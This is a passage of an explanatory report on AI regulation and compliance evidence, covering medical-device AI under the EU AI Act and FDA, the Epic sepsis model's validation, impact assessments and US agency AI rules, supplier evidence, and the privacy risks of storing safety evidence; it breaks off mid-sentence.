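The company does not have to go through two procedures. It follows the one for its device class, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements along the way. The company keeps a single technical file and can add the AI Act's procedures to the quality management system it already has. What changes is the content:

| Subject | Device law | What the AI Act adds |
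|---|---|---|
| Performance | Clinical evidence of safety, performance and, where applicable, benefit to patients | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Data | Reliable clinical data that represent the intended patients | Checks of the training, validation and test data, including for bias |
| Traceability | Tracking of the device through the supply chain | Logs of how the software behaves |
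| Risks | Health and safety | Fundamental rights |
| After the sale | Monitoring of performance and reports of adverse events | Interaction with other AI systems, and monitoring by the hospital |

The clinical evidence is probably the most valuable item in the table, and device law is what requires it. A provider could meet every test threshold under the AI Act without showing that any patient was better off.

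The outside check may also cover only a sample of a company's devices. Before issuing a certificate, a notified body needs to read the technical documentation of only one representative device per category for Class IIa, and one per group of similar devices for Class IIb. MDCG confirms that these sampling rules also apply to AI. If the company sells five Class IIa products in one category, the notified body might read the file on a different product and certify the X-ray software without examining its test results.

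Human oversight also needs some adjustment for medicine. The AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system and stop it. The MDCG warns that a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow intervention at critical points in an operation if stopping would endanger the patient. The manufacturer has to work out in its risk assessment when an override is safe.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

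Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to them in full. Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move the device regulations to Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply. In the final agreement of 7 May, legislators moved machinery but not medical devices. The European Union postponed the requirements for devices to 2 August 2028, so the August 2027 dates in the MDCG's answers no longer apply.

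The Omnibus also overturned one of those answers. The MDCG had applied the exemption for older systems to individual units, so each copy sold after the deadline would have to comply. Under the Omnibus, a single copy sold before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same design.

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and manufacturers may then no longer have to meet the overlapping duties in the AI Act. Notified bodies for medical devices can assess AI under their existing approval if the authorities have checked certain competences, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this interim power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the requirements begin in August 2028. If authorities are slow to process the applications, there could be too few approved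 bodies by then.

### The proposed revision of device law

The May agreement on the Omnibus does not move medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, but a separate bill would. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December, would make this change and revise both device regulations. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warned in September in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that devices could still leave the AI Act this way. Two law firms had treated the May agreement as final. Taylor Wessing wrote that "the answer is now settled," and Gleiss Lutz concluded that the move would not happen, but this is correct only for the Omnibus.

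The bill is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), the full Parliament was expected to vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text. Until they do, manufacturers should plan for Section A.

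Another part of the bill has attracted less attention but could matter just as much. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), it would put some software in lower risk classes, where no notified body is involved. Software that dropped to Class I would normally also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, even if devices stayed in Section A.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This can be a fairly weak test if the older device was not very good. New types of device and the highest-risk devices need more evidence.

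The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a device. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, validate the model on data kept separate from the training data, report results for relevant subgroups with their uncertainty, and explain how they will monitor performance after sale. The FDA listed the final version as a priority for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, so a manufacturer should check which version applies before it designs a study. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions and delay.

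Suppose the company tests its X-ray software on 2,000 images, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. The software finds 380 of the 400, or 95%. For patients over 80, it finds 34 of 40, or 85%. With so few patients, the true figure for this group could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The company can report that the software seems to do worse for patients over 80, but it would need several hundred more of them to find out by how much.

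Manufacturers can also have future changes approved in advance. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency explained it in final guidance in December 2024. A "predetermined change control plan" describes the planned changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company might plan to retrain its software for a new portable scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds at least 94% of collapsed lungs in images the developers have never seen. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release that version without a new application.

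The MDCG confirms that device makers in the EU can similarly use the AI Act's exception for changes planned in the original conformity assessment. Both systems depend on the plan being specific, because a reviewer cannot check a statement like "We will improve the model."

The FDA does not review all medical software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a device if, among other things, it does not analyse images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The X-ray software is still a device because it analyses images. The FDA previously also treated decision-support software that gives a single recommendation as a device. Under guidance revised in January 2026, it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hospitals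 will therefore probably buy more software whose evidence no regulator has seen.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the FDA had not cleared it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

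In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles, John Donnelly and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared a sepsis prediction model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

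| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Of the 843 patients it identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Alerts for the other 660 would have added little to what staff already knew.

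The study covered one hospital system, and Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection has some merit, but in making it Epic also concedes that a hospital can't determine from the vendor's figures how the model will perform there.

Part of the gap seems to arise because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Fahad Kamran, Donna Tjandra, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the same university showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that the timing of predictions matters too. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model's AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. The model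 apparently picked up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. A hospital that wants an early warning therefore needs the 0.53 figure, although a vendor could truthfully report 0.87.

The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on clinicians' antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. These changes probably make the model more useful, but a hospital that retrains it has a new version that only the hospital can test.

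Many hospitals do not test the models they use. Paige Nong, Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from their health record supplier. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. The survey did not establish how good the evaluations were, so these figures may well overstate how many hospitals test their models adequately.

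### What the hospital has to add

Even if the X-ray software is as accurate in the hospital as in the company's test, its alerts will be much less reliable. In the test, a fifth of the images showed a collapsed lung. If the software also wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy lungs, 380 of its 540 alerts were correct, or 70%. If only 1% of the hospital's 20,000 X-rays a year show a collapsed lung, the software will find 190 of the 200 cases and raise 1,980 false alarms. About one alert in eleven will be correct, and radiologists may start to ignore them.

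The hospital can learn this before the software affects any patient. It can run the software without showing staff the output, then compare the results with the radiologists' final diagnoses. In three months it would collect about 50 cases. If the software finds 45 of them, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could be between about 79% and 96%, so the hospital could not tell whether the software performs as advertised or distinctly worse. Smaller hospitals would do better to pool their results.

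The evidence therefore divides roughly like this:

| Question | Manufacturer's evidence | Hospital's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Clinical validation on the intended patients | Silent test on local patients and scanners |
| For whom does it work less well? | Results by subgroup | Results for groups common in this hospital |
| Do people use it properly? | Usability tests, instructions, advice on training | Training records, how often radiologists disagree with it |
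| Does it still work? | Monitoring across customers | Local error rates, repeated after updates or a change of scanner |

Much of the right-hand column is good practice but not legally required. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the hospital will have much the same duties as the bank with its scoring tool, including staff oversight, monitoring and keeping logs, but it will not have to run a local test. If it wants to check for bias by ethnic origin, EU law now permits deployers to use the necessary data under strict conditions, but does not require them to. Health privacy law also limits what the hospital can keep.

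The Act gives patients fewer protections than it gives loan applicants. The duties to tell people about the system, assess its impact on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions apply to uses listed in Annex III, which covers assessing loan applicants' credit but not reading X-rays.

A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule required American hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Another rule required suppliers of certified health record software to give users standard information about predictive tools, including how they were validated. The US health department proposed dropping that requirement in December 2025, so a hospital that relies on the information should also secure it by contract.

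### Accreditation and purchasing

Manufacturers do not have to follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 to sell a medical device in the EU or the US. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have been based on ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. The two AI frameworks matter mainly when a hospital organises its own controls or chooses a supplier.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and staff training, which largely overlap with NIST's four functions. It is voluntary, so hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it. A hospital that already keeps an inventory and test records under the NIST framework would have most of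 what the guidance recommends.

A hospital buying an AI system can ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but one would not have helped Michigan, because an auditor could have certified Epic's management system without calculating an AUC. The hospital would learn more from the validation study, the definition of the condition, the results by subgroup and the point in treatment at which the vendor measured accuracy. It should also secure the right to run a silent test before paying in full.

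### Do the AI rules make devices safer?

Manufacturers say that device law already covers most of what the AI Act requires and that a second law mainly adds paperwork. MedTech Europe (2026), their European trade association, wanted a "single, sector-specific compliance pathway" with the AI requirements built into the device regulations. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it welcomed Parliament's March position because the requirements for human oversight, data governance and logging would remain, and the existing notified bodies would check them. According to a speaker quoted by RAPS, the Commission's proposed revision is also meant to keep device law as the main safety framework for medical AI.

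The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) supports strict device rules but considers software certification so slow and expensive that it may delay new treatments. Such delays can also harm patients, though the association does not estimate how many.

Health Action International, which campaigns on patients' access to medicines and health technology, makes the opposing case in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It argued that devices in Section B would still be called high-risk but would have no meaningful high-risk obligations. It did not accept that copying the requirements into device law would close the gap. According to Gleiss Lutz, the pending bill would require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts further rules under the MDR. That would leave the Commission considerable discretion over the content and timing of those rules.

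Manufacturers have a good case against duplication. If a notified body has already examined whether the clinical data represent the intended patients, a second report on the same question gives patients no extra protection. But device law deals mainly with manufacturers, and a hospital was best placed to discover the sepsis model's failure. Moving devices to Section B would remove the hospital's duties under Article 26 to oversee and monitor the software, unless device law replaced them. The Omnibus offers a more careful way to reduce the overlap, because it lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law is equivalent and leaves Article 26 unchanged.

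## What public bodies must show, and what large companies demand from suppliers

Suppose a ministry buys a tool that reads applications for housing benefit and recommends whether to grant them. A family refused by the ministry cannot apply elsewhere. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the tool is high-risk. Unlike most deployers, the ministry must assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and must register that use.

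### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private entities that provide public services, and from lenders and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. A private school that marks exams with AI would probably have to do one, while a supermarket chain that sorts CVs with AI would not. The duty covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure.

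The amended article, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, lists six elements. For the housing benefit tool they might look like this:

| Element | What the ministry might write |
|---|---|
| Process | The tool reads payslips, calculates income and recommends a decision, and a caseworker decides |
| Period and frequency | From January 2028, about 50,000 applications a year |
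| People affected | Applicants and their families, including 2,000 applicants a year with foreign-language payslips |
| Risks of harm | The tool misreads a payslip, and a family that is entitled to the benefit loses its flat |
| Human oversight | Before each refusal, a caseworker compares the calculated income with the payslip |
| Response to harm | Back payment, a complaints office, and an official who can switch the tool off |

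The ministry must take the vendor's instructions for use into account when it describes the risks, so its description will probably omit any weakness the vendor has not disclosed. Article 27 mainly requires descriptions. The ministry does not have to test whether caseworkers catch misread payslips, and the article sets no level of harm at which it must stop using the tool. The ministry must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval.

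In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or one done by the provider. This makes sense if 300 towns use the same tool for the same benefit, but a town with many seasonal workers would need to rewrite the rows on people and risks. A deployer must update the assessment when any of the six elements changes.

The ministry will usually also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This older duty is stricter in some ways. The ministry must explain why it needs to process the data and whether the processing is proportionate, neither of which Article 27 mentions. If the risk remains high despite its safeguards, the ministry must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing.

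The two assessments overlap, and the Omnibus now lets a deployer refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them. This saves work, but readers could not learn from a copied passage on encryption how many families might wrongly lose their benefit.

Deployers will have to submit their results on a template questionnaire that the AI Office must develop. The Office was still working on it in July 2026, according to the compliance vendor Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has called for clear and consistent guidance on these assessments. Until the template appears, a ministry can collect the six elements itself. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) may help, as it proposes the key elements of a model template.

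### Registration and the 2030 date

Public authorities must register their use of an Annex III system in the EU database, with a summary of their fundamental rights assessment and, if they made one, their data protection assessment. A refused applicant or a journalist could then look up which risks the authority had identified. If the vendor has not registered the system, the authority must not use it and must inform the vendor or distributor, so it should check the database before signing a contract.

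Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a non-public section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Their entries also omit the description of the system's data and operating logic and the summaries of the impact assessments. Secrecy can be justified for details that would help a suspect avoid detection, but it is harder to justify for a summary of risks to asylum seekers, who may lose more from an error than a benefit applicant and have fewer ways to discover it.

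Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's edition, police who use AI to identify people in recorded footage must also document each use in the police file and report annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities.

Older systems are a larger gap, because those meant for public authorities don't have to comply until 2 August 2030 unless their design changes significantly first. If the ministry installed its tool in November 2027, it could process about 133,000 applications before it needed a fundamental rights assessment or a registration. Data protection law would still apply.

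The 2030 deadline covers high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities". That clearly includes a benefits tool, but it is less clear whether it includes a CV-sorting tool that the vendor sells to anyone. If the vendor advertises the tool to public employers, the deadline presumably applies. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so in some countries a ministry that misses the deadline may face little more than an order and bad publicity.

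### The American rules for federal agencies

US federal agencies have had to meet comparable requirements since April 2026 under memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum, OMB director Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), excludes national security systems and exempts intelligence agencies from the main safeguards.

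The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions on benefits, loans, federal hiring and criminal suspects. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. For high-impact AI it must do the following:

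- test the system before deployment and prepare a plan to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- offer people a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The American impact assessment is more demanding than Article 27 in several respects. The agency compares the expected benefits with its existing process, examines the quality of the data and estimates the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. An official must also sign to accept the risk, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody decided to take it.

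However, M-25-21 is an internal government instruction. It creates no rights for the public, so a refused applicant cannot sue an agency merely for skipping a test. OMB can also rewrite the memo without Congress.

If a high-impact use does not meet the requirements, the agency must safely end it, with two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it annually, and the agency must publish a summary.

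OMB followed this in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, on the political neutrality of language models that agencies buy. OMB also uses the memorandum to tell agencies what documentation to request from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, in which a developer summarises a model's tests and limits.

### How agencies met the 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. The government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, 445 of them high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses.

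The news outlet FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported all safeguards in place; listed one high-impact use |
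| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring rules unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Two high-impact uses, neither with information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
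| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No public update |

NASA told FedScoop that its system had the proper safeguards, although its own inventory showed that some were unfinished. MeriTalk reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment before the deadline. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not post its update until July.

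*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a count of the consolidated inventory by the website AI Analytics, suggests that documented testing was rare. Agencies reported completed testing for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and testing in progress for 82, and gave no information for the other 318. These figures probably understate the testing, because some of the systems were not yet in use and the count may miss later updates. Even so, an outsider can't tell from the inventory whether most of the high-impact systems work.

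The deadline made some agencies withdraw or document their systems. For others, reclassifying a system was easier than testing it. OMB presumes certain uses to be high-impact, but agencies decided that 110 of these were not, often because the AI was not a "principal basis" for the decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls this definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, argues that asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier.

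Friedler's test seems better, because an agency can always say that the real basis for a decision is the caseworker who signs it. M-25-21 partly addresses this argument by stating that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). The AI Act has no such exception for tools that rank applicants.

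The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general said the agency needed to classify such uses better, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

Waivers were rare in April, but DHS has since allowed broader waivers of its own AI policy. A directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB memo M-25-21 still limits them. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that nobody independent reviews these waivers, that they don't have to expire, and that DHS doesn't have to tell Congress or the public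 about them. His criticism is strongest for bans that exist only in the directive, because OMB's reporting requirements may not cover waivers of those bans.

### How evidence passes along a supply chain

Large companies have the same difficulty as agencies when they buy AI, because much of the evidence belongs to their suppliers, or to their suppliers' suppliers. The AI Act deals with two of the links in this supply chain.

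Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with any firm that supplies a component, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For a scoring tool that uses income data from a credit bureau, the agreement could cover how the bureau collects the data, how often the data are wrong and how soon the bureau will report a fault. The supplier can still protect its trade secrets, so the two firms may disagree about how much the provider needs.

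Since August 2025, Article 53 has required makers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on them information that helps those firms understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Annex XII lists the minimum information required, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data.

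The Annex XII list does not expressly include test results. The model's maker must record its evaluations in a separate file, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. A firm building a benefits tool may therefore be told the maximum length of document the model can read without being told how often it makes mistakes in reading them. The firm could argue that it needs error rates to understand the model's limitations, but it would be safer to ask for them in the contract.

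Makers of open-source models generally do not owe the Article 53 information, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 25(4) exempts other open-source components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. A vendor that downloads a free model may therefore need an agreement with a company it has had no contact with. In practice, the vendor will probably accept the licence and do the tests itself.

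### Questionnaires and certificates

A bank or manufacturer with hundreds of software suppliers can't read every technical file, so it often starts with a questionnaire. The answers are useful if the buyer asks for something it can check:

| Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Do you test for bias? | What was the error rate for each group, and how many people were in it? |
| Do you monitor the system? | What was the last fault you found, and how did you correct it? |
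| Do you use third-party models? | Which model and version, and how much notice do you get of updates? |
| Is a human in control? | How often do users override the system? |

A supplier can truthfully answer "yes" to every question on the left even if its tool performs badly. The questions on the right take longer to answer, and many suppliers will refuse to share some of the details. The buyer may be able to claim damages for a false answer, particularly if the contract incorporates the questionnaire.

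Questionnaires also take suppliers a lot of time. If 50 customers each send 200 questions a year and each answer takes five minutes, the supplier spends more than 800 hours answering them. Industry groups have responded with standard questionnaires, and some buyers accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, added a section on AI systems to its data protection requirements for suppliers in 2024 and accepts the certificate as independent assurance for that section.

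A buyer can go further and make certification a condition of bidding. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to have an outsider examine their procedures, but it shuts out small suppliers that can't afford the audits, even if their tools are better. For most purchases, a buyer could sensibly accept the certificate in place of answers to general questions about policies and training, and require every supplier to provide test results for the tool it is offering.

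### When no one holds all the evidence

Suppose the vendor built the ministry's housing benefit tool on another company's language model. The vendor is the provider, the ministry is the deployer, and the ministry has no contract with the model company.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How the ministry can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data, evaluations and updates | Model company | Through the vendor, if the vendor can get it |
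| Tests of the whole tool and its risk file | Vendor | By contract |
| Real payslips, caseworkers' corrections and appeals | Ministry | It already has them, but the vendor does not |

In May 2028 the model company updates its model, which now reads long documents better but confuses gross and net pay more often on foreign-language payslips. The tool's error rate for these payslips rises from 1% to 5%, or from 20 to 100 cases a year. The error rate across all 50,000 applications rises by only 0.16 percentage points, which nobody is likely to notice.

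The vendor repeats its standard test on 500 payslips, of which 20 are in a foreign language. At the new error rate, there is a 36% chance that the tool reads all 20 correctly. A single mistake would be weak evidence of a change, since the old version had an 18% chance of making at least one. With 400 foreign-language payslips, the vendor would expect about 4 mistakes before the update and 20 afterwards, so it would almost certainly notice the change.

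This can happen even if none of the three is careless. The model company does not know that anyone uses its model for housing benefit in this country. The vendor tested the tool but never sees the appeals. The ministry sees them but may not know that the model has changed. Its fundamental rights assessment lists misread payslips as a risk, and it relies on caseworkers to catch the errors. Caseworkers can do this only if they can read the payslips themselves.

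The vendor bears much of the legal responsibility and, as the provider, has to correct the tool. If the market surveillance authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help. But the ministry still has to repay the families and explain its decisions to them, so it has good reason to secure more evidence in advance.

The ministry could require the vendor to use a fixed version of the model, give 30 days' notice of any update and record the model version in every log entry. The vendor would need matching terms from the model company under Article 25(4). A small vendor may not get them from a large model company, so the ministry should check whether the vendor has them before it buys.

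The ministry can also test the tool without seeing inside it. The American rules require agencies to do this when they lack access to a system's code, model or data. They must either query the system and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. This lack of access may be common, since officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they buy AI as an ongoing service. Querying is usually better, because a vendor that has the test data could tune its tool to them, and handing over real payslips as test data would expose applicants' finances.

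For example, the ministry could have staff check 400 old foreign-language payslips by hand and run 20 of them through the tool each working day. If the error rate rose to 5%, the tool would make about 20 mistakes in the month's test instead of 4. By then it would also have misread about eight real applicants' payslips, which the ministry could find and correct.

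## How evidence of safety becomes a store of sensitive data

To test its housing benefit tool, the ministry keeps 400 old payslips in one folder, each with the income that staff worked out by hand. It already had the payslips, but they were spread across 400 case files. A thief or a careless contractor can now copy them all at once.

The data-handling risk of safety evidence is the risk of harm from data that an organisation collects, copies, keeps or shares to prove that a system is safe, and would not otherwise hold in that form. To identify such data, one compares what the organisation holds with what it would hold if nobody had asked for proof.

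Gathering evidence that an AI system is safe can create privacy risks beyond those of building or using it. A bank needs an applicant's income to decide on a loan, so someone could steal that figure from the loan system even if the bank gathered no safety evidence. Similarly, a language model can repeat personal details from its training data whether or not anyone tests it. But if the bank sends a copy of the application to an outside tester to show that its system is safe, someone could also steal the copy from the tester.

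Many records are both evidence of safety and a tool for repairing faults. Engineers would keep logs for repairs even without safety rules. If they would keep 30 days of logs and the bank keeps six months as evidence, only the extra five months count as data-handling risk added by the evidence. In practice, it is often hard to separate logs kept for repairs from logs kept as evidence, because engineers and auditors can use the same ones.

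### What the evidence contains

| Evidence | Sensitive content | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Inputs, scores and clerks' reasons; for language models, whole prompts and answers | Commit fraud or blackmail |
| Test sets | Real customer or patient records, with the correct answers | Identify people, or tune a system to pass the test |
| Bias tests | Ethnic origin, health, religion | Target or discriminate against people |
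| Risk files and security tests | Weaknesses the provider has not fixed | Attack the system |
| Technical documentation | Design choices, data sources, thresholds | Copy the product or manipulate its scores |
| Settings of testing tools | Keys and passwords for other systems | Use those systems at the owner's expense |

Bias tests fit the definition most clearly. A bank does not need applicants' ethnic origin to decide on their loans, so if it asks for this information to check its tool for bias, it holds the data only because of the test. If the data leaks, applicants cannot change their ethnic origin as they could a password.

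A record of a system's weaknesses can endanger that system. The American water utility's storm test results show exactly which river conditions make its system add too little chlorine. Engineers need these details to fix the problem, but a saboteur could also use them.

The OCC also wants examiners to consider data that a system generates while it runs. According to Morrison Foerster, its November framework suggests that banks consider "new data created through prompts, outputs, embeddings, logs, feedback, or synthetic generation". Suppose a loan officer asks a language model whether an applicant who is having cancer treatment can afford the repayments. The answer adds a judgment about her that was not in the bank's files, and the log now contains health data where people are unlikely to look for it.

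An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can find similar texts. Databases of embeddings often store the original text next to the numbers. The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) reports that in 2024 the security company Legit Security found hundreds of open-source language model servers and embedding databases leaking personal and corporate data, including emails, financial records and keys.

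Logs can also contain data their owners cannot read. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw in the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which return some of a model's hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks. Researchers used weaker models to recover reasoning, keys and passwords from these blocks, and found thousands of private items in public logs. A company could therefore have published a password even after checking the visible text of a log.

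### Where the copies go

The record of one refused loan can end up in many places. The bank has it in its log, and the vendor may have a copy. If the vendor pays another company to monitor the tool, that company gets a copy too. An outside evaluator may receive the record in a test sample, an auditor may take it as proof that a clerk reviewed the refusal, and the supervisor may ask for it in an investigation. Another bank that is considering the tool should need only summary figures, but a vendor in a hurry may send the records behind them.

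That makes seven holders. If each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%. The 1% is an assumption, but at rates this low the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of holders.

A copy may also have weaker protection than the original. In August 2026 an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in an analytics tool used by Checkly, a company that monitors websites and software. According to Checkly's *Metabase Security Incident*, the attacker never entered the main platform but could read a database that held a copy of its operational data.

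Monitoring companies often hold the most detailed records. For systems built on language models, their platforms store full, searchable prompts and answers because customers pay for them. *The AI Observability Leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of LangSmith, which keeps ordinary records for 14 days but those with user feedback for 400. Customers of the hosted version cannot change either period. If someone clicks "thumbs down" on an answer about her depression, the conversation stays on file for more than a year longer. Complaints are some of a provider's most useful evidence, so the records it most wants to keep may also be among the most sensitive.

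Customers can ask some AI providers not to keep their prompts at all, but they have few ways to check whether the providers comply. In November 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) described a test in which the security company Dragos put canary tokens into two million prompts. A canary token is a planted marker, such as a fake key, that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Dragos found breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and cases where providers ignored the no-retention setting. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that thieves tried some of the planted keys within hours, and calls the setting "a promise, not a control". Dragos and McDaniel's employer both sell security products and benefit when customers are worried. Still, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for someone using a key that existed only in a prompt.

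Outside evaluators can hold a different kind of secret. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI companies' models, sorts its data into four classes. The least sensitive is what it has published, followed by unpublished results from public models, then outputs from unreleased models and hidden reasoning. The most sensitive class includes information about how companies design and train their models, when they plan to release them, and what has gone wrong internally. An evaluator of a credit-scoring tool would hold more ordinary material, but it faces the same difficulty, because deeper access helps it judge the system better but also gives it more sensitive data to lose.

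Following safety guidance can create more copies of sensitive records. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It recommends that they collect and retain evidence of incidents, work with outside auditors and evaluators, notify the government and share information publicly. Each recommendation has a good reason behind it, and the agencies also recommend securing the monitoring tools. But a company that follows all of this advice will probably have more sensitive records in more places.

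### Why stronger proof needs more records

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its tool makes more mistakes about one group of applicants than about another. The number of records it needs from each group is roughly

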